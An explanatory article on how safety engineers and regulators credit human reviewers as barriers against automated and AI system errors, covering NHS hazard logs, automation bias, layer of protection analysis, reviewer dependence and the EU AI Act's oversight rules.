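# Human oversight counted as a safety barrier, and the moral crumple zone

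## What it means to count a human as a barrier

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning a person to watch what the system does, check what it produces or approve what it is about to do. Hospitals use it with software that reads scans, car companies with self-driving prototypes, and software firms with AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Safety engineers often also list the person as a protective measure, alongside alarms and automatic shutdowns, and lower the estimated risk because the person is there. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger system of risk management. Counting people as barriers is older than modern AI. *Human Factors in Barrier Thinking* (2015), a conference talk on process safety, described human performance as the most widely used barrier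 in industries where major accidents can happen.

The row below is an invented example of how such an entry might look in a British hospital's records for an AI tool that drafts discharge letters.

| Hazard | Cause | Measure | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letter gives ten times the prescribed dose | AI tool misreads the prescription record | A clinician reviews every output | High: 4 of 5 (likelihood high, harm major) | Acceptable: 2 of 5 (likelihood very low, harm major) |

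The ratings follow the matrix in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a log of generic hazards in health software. The matrix combines five grades of likelihood with five grades of consequence into a rating from 1 to 5. For a major harm, a high likelihood gives 4, a medium or low likelihood gives 3, and only a very low likelihood gives 2. So a developer who fills in this row claims that the reviewing clinicians lower the likelihood by three grades, from high to very low. Nothing else in the row can account for the drop, because the tool misreads records as often as before, and a tenfold dose that slips past the clinician does as much harm as it would have with no clinician there.

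The rating of 2 depends on clinicians correcting nearly every error the tool makes, but "A clinician reviews every output" describes only the checking. To correct an error, a clinician has to open the letter, have the original prescription available, compare the two and notice the wrong figure. If the tool writes 100 wrong doses a year and clinicians miss one in ten, ten letters go out wrong. If they miss half, fifty do. The row has no place to record this miss rate, which engineers call a barrier's probability of failure on demand.

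### Hazards, barriers and risk credit

A hazard is a potential source of harm. A developer or operator keeps a hazard log, which lists each hazard, its causes, the measures against it and the risk that remains. In health care, two British standards with legal force govern these logs: DCB0129 (NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, 2018) for organisations that build software, and DCB0160 for care organisations that deploy it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's log to follow each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. Both standards may change soon, since the standards directory page for DCB0129 invited views on improving them until 11 September 2026.

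The supplier also submits a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The log is part of that evidence, so an overstated row in the log becomes an overstated premise in the argument.

Risk credit is the reduction in estimated risk that an analyst claims because a barrier exists. In the invented row, it is the fall from 4 to 2. The credit given to a person depends partly on whether the initial risk rating already assumes that person is checking. NHS England's template has columns headed "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls", and *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy in the field, reports that organisations fill them in very differently. If one hospital rates the initial risk with the clinician already checking and another rates it as though nobody were, the same clinician gets no credit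 in the first hospital's log and a great deal in the second's.

A barrier is a measure meant to stop a fault from becoming harm. Many documents call the same thing a "safeguard", "mitigation" or "risk control", but some specialists define "barrier" more strictly. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) sets out the position of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a professional body. It reserves "barrier" for a control that could prevent the harm on its own, addresses the specific threat, and works independently of the other controls against that threat. Its example is a crane that might lift more than its capacity. The planning and lifting procedure is the barrier. The driver's competence and good communications are safeguards, which support the procedure, but nobody should treat them as the primary protection.

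By that standard, the clinician is a barrier only if the review alone would stop the wrong dose, and the row doesn't show whether it would. McLeod and Randle complain that risk diagrams often depend on human performance but rarely, if ever, specify how good it must be, whereas equipment in the same position typically comes with a specification. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall, who inspect North Sea oil and gas installations for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found much the same there, as they report in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* (2025). Operators had mature standards for valves and fire systems, but generally none for the tasks that people must perform. Without such a standard, the inspectors write, an element of a barrier loses credibility and may in practice be more of a safeguard than a barrier.

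### Four human roles

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. Four of them differ enough that evidence about one says little about the others.

| Role | What the person sees | Time available | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor (a safety driver in a test car) | The system acting in real time, for long stretches without fault | Often seconds once an error begins | The system's behaviour, by taking control or stopping it |
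| Reviewer (a clinician checking a drafted letter) | One case, together with the system's output on it | Minutes, or whatever the workload leaves | The output, before it takes effect |
| Approver (a user whose AI agent asks permission to delete files) | A request for one action, perhaps with little of the work behind it | As long as the agent waits and the user's patience lasts | Whether that action goes ahead |
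| Appeal official (a caseworker hearing a complaint about a stopped benefit) | A decision already in force, and the objection to it | Days or longer | The decision, but not harm already done |

Gaube and colleagues put monitors and reviewers together in a "real-time" layer, where people correct single outputs before harm occurs. They add a "systemic" layer, in which developers watch for problems such as declining accuracy across many cases, and a "compliance" layer, in which officers enforce rules and contracts. This is a sensible way to organise an institution, but it is too coarse for estimating risk, because a monitor has to stay alert through hours in which nothing goes wrong and then act at once, while a reviewer has more time but usually sees the system's answer before forming a view of the case. The systemic layer also works too slowly to prevent individual errors. Retraining the tool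 next month is valuable, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose in a letter sent today.

Approvers have become more common with AI agents. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk actions wait until a person has been shown the evidence and explicitly confirms them, and high-risk actions go through an independent check. The approver needs to see the evidence because the mistake may lie several steps before the action under review.

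An appeal official is a barrier only in a limited sense. European law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of an after-the-fact review. The official also sees only the cases that someone contests. A person who never learns of the error, or lacks the time to contest it, gets no protection from the official.

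### Automation bias and automation complacency

Two tendencies make people worse at catching a machine's errors than an analyst might assume. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

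One resulting mistake is an error of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, a driver may reverse into a low post because the parking sensor did not sound. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives a medical case in which software fails to warn of an excessive dose and the user, without a prompt, does not respond. The other is an error of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, a driver may follow the satnav into a one-way street past a visible no-entry sign.

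Skitka measured both forms in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. In a simplified flying task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

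Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the aid. In total, the aid failed twelve times, and the average student didn't catch a little over six of those failures. Excessive faith in the aid doesn't obviously explain this, since the students guessed it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94% for both announcements and instructions.

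The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. The aid was worth having, even though the students were a poor check on it. A manager deciding whether to introduce such a tool should consider all 100 events, but an analyst who claims risk credit for the human is making a claim about how the human performs on the twelve where the tool failed. The experiment's miss rate cannot be applied to hospitals or cockpits, because the participants were undergraduates meeting a course requirement and nobody could get hurt. Professionals with lives at stake might do better, though Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about experts is a reason not to assume it.

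### Two questions about the human

Checking whether the human reduces the risk by as much as the analyst claimed requires counting the system's errors that people catch and the ones they let through. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can also introduce errors, so the check must include harmful overrides, in which a person changes a correct output into a wrong one. Records of completed reviews are not enough because, as Kasneci and Kasneci observe, reviewers who approve most outputs unchanged may be working with an excellent tool or may be reviewing only as a formality.

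A case from Michigan shows why the words "as much as" matter. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires, frequently to mailboxes that nobody monitored, and when no reply came it began to take money from wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The audit was not a controlled experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. But even if human review explains the whole difference, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were false. Recording the remaining risk as acceptable in a log because of that review would have been a bad mistake.

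The other question is who gets blamed when the human fails, and whether that is just. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price discuss the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had proved error-prone, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering from one station to another without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. According to the account the scholars cite, nobody who developed or deployed the system had faced any known consequences.

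Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", and the best-known candidate is the safety driver of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A monitor with good information, enough time and working controls may still neglect the job, and then blame might be quite fair. Gaube and colleagues are worried about a different arrangement, in which people receive "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". In that arrangement, the risk credit was unjustified from the start, and the person who takes the blame had little chance of preventing the harm.

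### Reasons for a human besides catching errors

None of this settles whether a system should include a human. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine reasons why policymakers might want one, and only some concern performance. A human can correct errors and can take over or stop a system that breaks down ("resilience"). A human can also give reasons for a decision, which adds to its legitimacy; protect the dignity of the people it affects; answer for the outcome; stand in for other people and their values; slow the process down; keep a job that would otherwise disappear; or help users deal with the system. A regulator might reasonably want some of these benefits even if including a human made the system less accurate.

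Human discretion can make a system's estimates more accurate, but people also use it for other reasons, such as fairness. A system that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. A judge may depart from a sentencing guideline because applying it would be unfair, and some people hold that only a human can decide what is fair in such an exceptional case.

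So a finding that reviewers miss half of a tool's errors defeats a claim about risk, but not the other reasons for involving a human. A hospital that keeps a clinician in the process out of respect for its patients has a good reason to do so, but that doesn't make a wrong dose any less likely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain that policymakers rarely say which role they want the human to play, and without knowing that, nobody can assess whether the human is succeeding.

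The separation is imperfect, however, because several of the other reasons depend on the person exercising real judgement. A claimant gains little dignity from an official who confirms whatever the screen shows, and an explanation from someone who never considered the case is a poor justification for the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also report the scholar Ben Green's objection that oversight requirements often legitimise a government's use of faulty algorithms without fixing them. The wish for somebody to answer for the outcome raises the hardest problem here, because an institution can satisfy it formally by naming a person who lacks the time, information or authority to decide differently.

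## How safety engineers decide what a human barrier is worth

In the invented hazard log, the clinician counted for a three-grade reduction in likelihood, and the row included no reason for choosing three grades rather than one. Chemical engineers usually use a stricter method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), in which an analyst must give each barrier a number and defend it. Much of the British guidance on assigning these numbers to human barriers follows from an accident in December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar tanks then sent LOPA studies to the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose specialists found many problems in them.

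### Layer of protection analysis

A LOPA study concerns one accident, such as an explosion after a particular tank overflows. The analyst lists the faults that could start it, estimates how often each occurs in a year, and gives every barrier against that fault a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Multiplying these numbers gives the frequency of harm from that fault:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating fault × PFD of barrier 1 × PFD of barrier 2 × …

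The analyst repeats this for every initiating fault, adds up the results and compares the total with a target.

After Buncefield, regulators and industry wrote new guidance in the Process Safety Leadership Group. Its final report, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, gives an example of an initiating fault in which a worker does a weekly task and gets it wrong once in 100 attempts, or 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each error would overfill a tank unless an operator responded to an alarm or an automatic shutoff worked. The operator fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and the shutoff fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years. Without the operator it would overflow about once in 190 years, so the operator is credited with reducing the risk by a factor of ten.

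The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently of each other and of the initiating fault. If the operator who answers the alarm also made the original error, perhaps from exhaustion, 0.1 is the wrong number for that night. Like McLeod and Randle, the Leadership Group therefore counts only barriers that are independent and can prevent the accident on their own. It also requires them to be auditable, meaning the company keeps checking that they still work.

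An effective barrier needs a way to detect the danger, decide what to do and do it in time. An alarm alone only detects. A written procedure does none of the three, so the guidance does not count procedures as barriers. Some companies had counted them anyway. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies of fuel tanks for HSE. One company had multiplied its estimated risk by 0.2 because it trained its staff and by 0.5 because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these factors cut the estimate tenfold, and the reviewers suggested removing both.

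### The credit for answering an alarm

Safety engineers usually assign a PFD of 0.1 to an operator who responds to an alarm. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, allows a risk reduction of up to ten for this response. A company that wants more credit must meet BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for instrumented safety systems. The Leadership Group says a specialist must then estimate the chance of human error separately for observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. Even then, the group would not let any arrangement that includes an operator reach the standard's second integrity level, which starts at a PFD of 0.01.

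The figure of 0.1 is a limit on what a company may claim, not a measurement of how people perform. It covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve together. If the equipment fails on 4% of demands, the operator can fail on only about 6% before the combined probability of failure exceeds 0.1.

A company must meet several conditions to claim credit for an operator's response to an alarm. An operator must always be present, and the alarm must indicate the hazard clearly and stand out from the other alarms. The operating instructions must give the correct response. The Leadership Group advises caution before claiming any credit if the operator might have to ask a supervisor what to do. The operator must also have enough time to respond before it is too late to prevent the accident. The group warns that analysts often allow too little time for the response because it seems obvious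 to them. It tells them to consider operators who are new to the job or have never seen that alarm.

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say how much time operators need for their response to count as an independent protection layer (IPL). The three are consultants who help plants qualify people as barriers, so they are not hostile to the idea. They want operators to have more than five minutes if they can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if they must go out into the plant. They allow up to ten minutes of that time for deciding what to do, provided the operator has a troubleshooting guide. They give no credit if the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault.

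Training must reach everyone who might be on duty, including people who cover for illness and holidays. Bridges and colleagues argue that a procedure and a training programme are not enough to claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, though they say some organisations believe otherwise. Their method of estimating the PFD starts with an error probability of 0.0008 for someone who practises the response about 250 times a year. For someone who practises once a year, their formula raises this to about 0.022. The analyst then multiplies by penalties for poor conditions, such as 2 for slight fatigue and 5 for a boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes. The penalty is 20 for procedures that are no more than 75% accurate, a level they call normal for the industry. That penalty alone raises the PFD for the operator who practises once a year to 0.44, which is far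 too high for any credit. The penalties are rough, but they make it hard to regard 0.1 as a safe default.

The best evidence comes from 98 drills that Bridges and colleagues report from three companies. In each drill, a supervisor or colleague handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Every operator succeeded. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, depending on the alarm, and the operators had between 10 and 30 minutes. If all 98 drills tested the same skill, a true failure rate much above 3% is unlikely, and the consultants think such responses are similar enough to pool. The evidence for any single alarm is much weaker, because some alarms had only five drills, and operators who fail one time in three would still pass five in a row about 13% of the time. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, since the card told them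 about it.

### When inspectors refuse the credit

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), by an engineer at HSE's laboratory, describes three cases in which HSE would not accept a claim for the operator as a barrier. In the first, the operator acts through equipment that belongs to another barrier, so one stuck valve defeats both. In the second, the operator relies on the plant control system's own sensor and alarm, which may fail along with the control system. In the third, the operator has other demands on their time. This last ground is strict, since few workers have only one task.

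The Leadership Group allows an analyst to claim credit for a barrier that shares some parts with the initiating fault if a detailed study shows that the two are independent enough. The default, and the simplest approach, is to assume that a person whose error started the sequence will also respond wrongly to the alarm.

Few of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed were this careful. Companies usually gave operators a PFD of 0.1, copied from the standard without justification. One company listed failure of its automatic tank gauge as an initiating fault and then claimed credit for an operator who would respond to alarms from the same gauge. Eleven of the 15 sites relied on two successive alarms, each needing an operator to respond. If the same operator answers both, the 0.1 claimed for the second response is very doubtful.

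A former HSE inspector goes further in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, which states as an overriding principle that major hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm. The industry moved some way towards this after Buncefield. According to Chambers, people had previously both controlled tank filling and protected against overfilling, and afterwards they still did both, but with an electromechanical layer as backup.

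### Medical devices and cars

The medical device industry ranks the types of barrier instead of giving each one a number. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacture, and only then rely on information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users.

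For the tool that drafts discharge letters, a safe design might copy each dose directly from the prescription record, so that the tool never has to write one. A protective measure might block any letter in which the dose differs from the record. An instruction to clinicians to check the dose comes last, because the manufacturer can test the first two on every letter but can only ask clinicians to follow the third. A manufacturer may still rely on a clinician, but a manufacturer who goes straight to "A clinician reviews every output" has skipped asking whether a safer design could prevent a wrong dose and whether a protective measure could catch it.

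Car makers credit people differently, through a rating called controllability, which estimates how many drivers, or other people in traffic, could avert the harm from a hazardous event. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires car makers to rate each hazardous event for controllability, severity and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter). The three ratings together determine the integrity level, from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing.

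For the worst severity (life-threatening or fatal injury) and the highest exposure, the standard's table requires level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avert the harm, level C if at least 90% could, and level B if at least 99% could. An assumption about drivers can therefore lower the requirement by two levels. If the assumption is too optimistic, drivers fail more often than expected, and the manufacturer has also built the system to a lower level because it counted on them.

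The 99% category implies a failure rate of no more than 1% among ordinary members of the public, ten times better than the usual limit for a trained operator with an alarm. This can be reasonable for some faults, such as a slight pull to one side, which someone who is already steering will feel and correct almost without thinking. But the same estimate shouldn't carry over to a safety driver who has spent an hour watching the car drive itself.

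### An AI reviewer and an alarm responder

Whether a reviewer of an AI system's outputs deserves the same 0.1 as a trained operator depends on the conditions for that credit. The comparison below sets a well-prepared operator beside a typical reviewer on each condition.

| Condition | Operator responding to a tank alarm | Reviewer checking an AI system's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | A distinct alarm announces the danger | Usually none; a wrong output looks much like a correct one |
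| Defined action | Written instructions, such as stopping the transfer | Usually just "review"; the right correction depends on the case |
| Enough time | Calculated from how fast the tank fills | Whatever the workload leaves |
| Training and drills | Practice on this alarm, perhaps once a year | Training in using the tool, often without practice in catching its errors |
| Independence | A separate sensor, and a valve that has not failed | The reviewer reads the output of the system whose fault they must find |
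| Proof by test | Timed drills with recorded results | Often only a record that the review took place |

The reviewer's lack of an alarm matters most. An operator who hears an alarm knows that something is wrong and has to decide what to do about it, whereas a reviewer must first find the error, in one output out of perhaps hundreds. The 98 drills left out this step, so even the best evidence for the operator's 0.1 does not cover the hardest part of the reviewer's job. An error of a kind the reviewer has never seen is also rather like the novel fault for which Bridges and colleagues allow no credit.

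Independence depends on what the reviewer looks at. When one worker checks another, the Leadership Group's useful test is to ask why the checker should spot an error that the first worker missed. If both relied on the same wrong information, the check has no benefit. A clinician who compares a discharge letter with the original prescription can catch cases where the tool misread the prescription, but a mistake in the prescription itself may mislead both the clinician and the tool.

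The group also points out that a check sometimes begins only when the first worker reports a task as finished, so nobody checks a task the worker forgot. An AI system that selects cases for human review creates the same gap, because reviewers never see the cases it wrongly leaves out.

Reviewers seldom work in an emergency, can sometimes put a difficult case aside, and may know things about a patient that the software doesn't, so some might well have a miss rate below 0.1. But that figure is for people who respond to alarms, and it isn't evidence that reviewers do better. An analyst who wants to use it for reviewers needs to measure their miss rate.

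### What happens if the number is wrong

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year, 1% of them contain a harmful error, and a reviewer checks every decision before it takes effect. The safety case gives the reviewer a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, so 100 of the 1,000 errors are expected to get through. If the reviewer actually misses 40% of errors, 400 get through, four times as many as expected.

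The reviewer also sees 99,000 correct outputs and may wrongly change some of them. Wrongly changing just 0.5% would create 495 new errors and bring the total to 895. The reviewer would then have cut errors from 1,000 to 895, or by about 10%, instead of the 90% claimed in the safety case.

| Illustrative case | AI errors missed | New errors from overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
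| Reviewer as credited (PFD 0.1) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Miss rate 0.4 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Miss rate 0.4, and 0.5% of correct outputs reversed | 400 | 495 | 895 |

Such a low override rate does so much damage because correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1. With a miss rate of 0.4, the reviewer corrects 600 of the 1,000 errors, but wrongly changing just over 0.6% of the correct outputs would add as many new ones. The total treats all errors as equally serious, but they may not be. If the AI's errors are overdoses and the reviewer's are needless delays, 895 errors with the reviewer could be much better than 1,000 without.

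The LOPA formula has no term for harmful overrides. This is a fair simplification at a fuel depot, where an operator who stops a transfer for no reason mostly costs the company money. When a reviewer's wrong decision can deny someone a benefit or a treatment, an analyst using the formula has to add that term.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01) only if their misses are independent. But an error that got past one person is likely to be hard to see, and the second person often has the same training, the same screen and the knowledge that a colleague has already approved the case.

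The nuclear industry has a standard way to allow for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. It has five levels of dependence between two human actions, each with a formula for the chance that the second fails if the first has failed. In the table, N is the chance that the second reviewer would miss an error if working independently, here 0.1.

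| Dependence | Chance that the second also misses | With N = 0.1 | Both miss | Errors let through out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.010 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 | 23 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 55 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 100 |

With high dependence, the second reviewer misses (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 of the errors that the first let through. The pair therefore misses 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 of all errors, more than five times the 0.01 expected if the reviewers were independent. The formula never gives a value below one half, however good the second reviewer is, so adding that person can at best halve the number of errors that get through.

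Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the fractions and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have mostly kept using them unchanged. An analyst should take only the direction and rough size of the effect from the table.

Choosing the level of dependence also takes judgement. The Leadership Group describes dependence as high when a checker could work out the right answer alone, but has a common link with the first person or is likely to make the same error. Two clinicians who read the same AI draft fit that description fairly well. If neither has any source except the draft, dependence may be complete, in which case the second clinician adds nothing. The group advises analysts to claim no risk reduction for the check if they are in doubt or can't justify a figure.

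In *LOPA and Human Reliability*, Bridges and Clark (2011) are stricter about who counts as a separate checker. If one member of a workgroup makes the initiating error, they normally give no credit to anyone else in the group, including its supervisors, because people who work together come to trust each other. They usually don't count a plant's maintenance and operations departments as checks on each other either. Checkers earn credit only if they come from separate staff, they have an incentive to find and report mistakes, and audits show that they work independently.

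A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. The Leadership Group warns that people who know someone will check their work may rely on the checker to find their mistakes. Suppose this raises the first reviewer's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2, and the second's independent miss rate also rises to 0.2 because a colleague has already looked. With high dependence, the second then misses 0.6 of the errors the first let through, so the pair's combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Together they would let through 120 errors in 1,000, 20 more than one careful reviewer working alone.

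## How hazard logs and laws count the reviewer

A company that counts an operator as a safety barrier at a fuel depot has to estimate the probability that the operator will fail and defend that estimate. When a company lists a reviewing clinician as a control in an NHS hazard log, it typically rates the risk before and after the control but doesn't estimate how many errors the clinician will miss. Laws on automated decisions also rely on reviewers, and whether some of these laws apply depends on whether a reviewer is present.

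### AI scribes in the English NHS

An AI scribe drafts a clinician's notes from a consultation or dictation. Completed hazard logs for scribes are hard to find in public. The supplier Accurx provides its DCB0129 documents on request. NHS England promised template hazard logs for early 2026 in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, but its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, with updates to April 2026, still lists example logs as forthcoming in 2026 and 2027. Without a published log that includes scores, the best evidence of how clinicians appear in these logs is the guidance for the practices that write them.

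An NHS hazard log for a product without AI has one column for all proposed mitigations, whether in design, testing, training or business process. Software that blocks an error therefore goes in the same column as a request that staff look out for it, although ISO 14971 gives the software priority. The assessment also records risk that the supplier transfers to "implementers", the organisations that install the product.

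With a scribe, much of that risk falls on the clinician. Londonwide LMCs, in *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice*, advises GP practices to log hazards such as missing or incorrect information. Essex LMC's *GPCE Guidance on the use of AI enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) requires GPs to validate, correct and sign off everything the scribe drafts. Kafico's *Heidi Scribe* (2025), a guide to one such product, tells patients that their doctor reviews and finalises the text it produces. *AI in practice*, from North Central London ICB, a local NHS board, lists reminding staff to double-check copied text as an example of a safety measure. A reminder may make the check more likely, but it can't find an error, so McLeod and Randle would call it a safeguard at most.

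Two organisations keep hazard logs for the same scribe, the supplier under DCB0129 and the practice under DCB0160, so they can easily credit the same clinician twice. Suppose the supplier rates a major harm as highly likely, which gives 4 on the matrix in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, and lowers the rating to 3 because a clinician will review each note. The practice starts from the supplier's 3, adds "GPs check every note before signing" and lowers the rating to 2, although nobody has done any extra checking. If each reduction stood for a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, combining the two logs would give 0.01 for one GP's review.

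*What's my role?* (2024) contains a more detailed hazard table, for software that makes predictions about patients with type 2 diabetes. For a wrong prediction, the listed measures are to use explanations of the software's output, follow patients' progress to check its performance, and "prioritise clinical expertise". The table lists the same measures for a correct prediction that the clinician disagrees with. In that case, prioritising the clinician's view is a harmful override, because it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Nobody in the clinic knows at the time whether the software or the clinician is right. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the measure helps only when clinicians are right in more than half of the disagreements, which a developer would have to measure. The paper also suggests that the software may increase clinicians' burden of risk, because they have to deal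 with problems that other people partly introduced.

Some guidance acknowledges that the human check is weak and then relies on it anyway. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario ambient scribe* (2025) warns that clinicians who accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete are susceptible to automation bias. Its next sentence requires the same clinicians to review every output. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*, a consultation draft, predicts that radiologists "will often challenge" the AI's interpretations because they understand its limitations.

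That prediction may be right, but developers need data to check it. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that four of 11 studies described ways of reducing risk, including a human in the loop. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. Even with those figures, developers could not calculate a miss rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong.

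NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance* is more specific about what checking involves. Copilot is an office assistant that NHS England bars from clinical decisions. Users must verify information in its outputs against an independent second source where possible, which at least gives them a way to find errors that look plausible.

A signature doesn't prove that the check took place. MDA National (2026), an Australian organisation that advises doctors, warns that once AI-generated notes enter a patient's record, the clinician is treated as having reviewed and approved them, whether or not they did. An auditor who counted approved notes would therefore count every one of them as reviewed.

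English suppliers already have reason to provide better evidence. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, explains that a clinical safety case usually argues from risk, so it must show that the relevant risks are understood and sufficiently dealt with. Compliance with a technical standard is not enough. The evidence may also go out of date. Khozam (2025), in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that the two NHS standards assume that software behaves consistently and that tests reveal every risk, and that neither assumption holds for AI. If an update changes the kinds of error a scribe makes, the rate at which clinicians missed the old version's errors may not apply to the new one.

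### Articles 9, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out its main rules on human oversight in its requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category includes AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. Article 9 doesn't expressly require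 the provider to test the system and its human overseer together, although that is the test that would show what the overseer contributes.

Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on its output.

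The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on CCTV against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can set this requirement aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

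The word "separately" matters because, under high dependence, a second checker can at best halve the number of errors. Two officers comparing the same poor photographs, both knowing that the software has found a match, might easily make the same mistake. An officer who first had to pick the person out of several similar faces, without seeing the software's answer, would be a more independent check.

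Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. That support should include enough time to do the job, but the article doesn't limit how many cases one person may review.

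These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the annex and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When a reviewer takes a decision outside the law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

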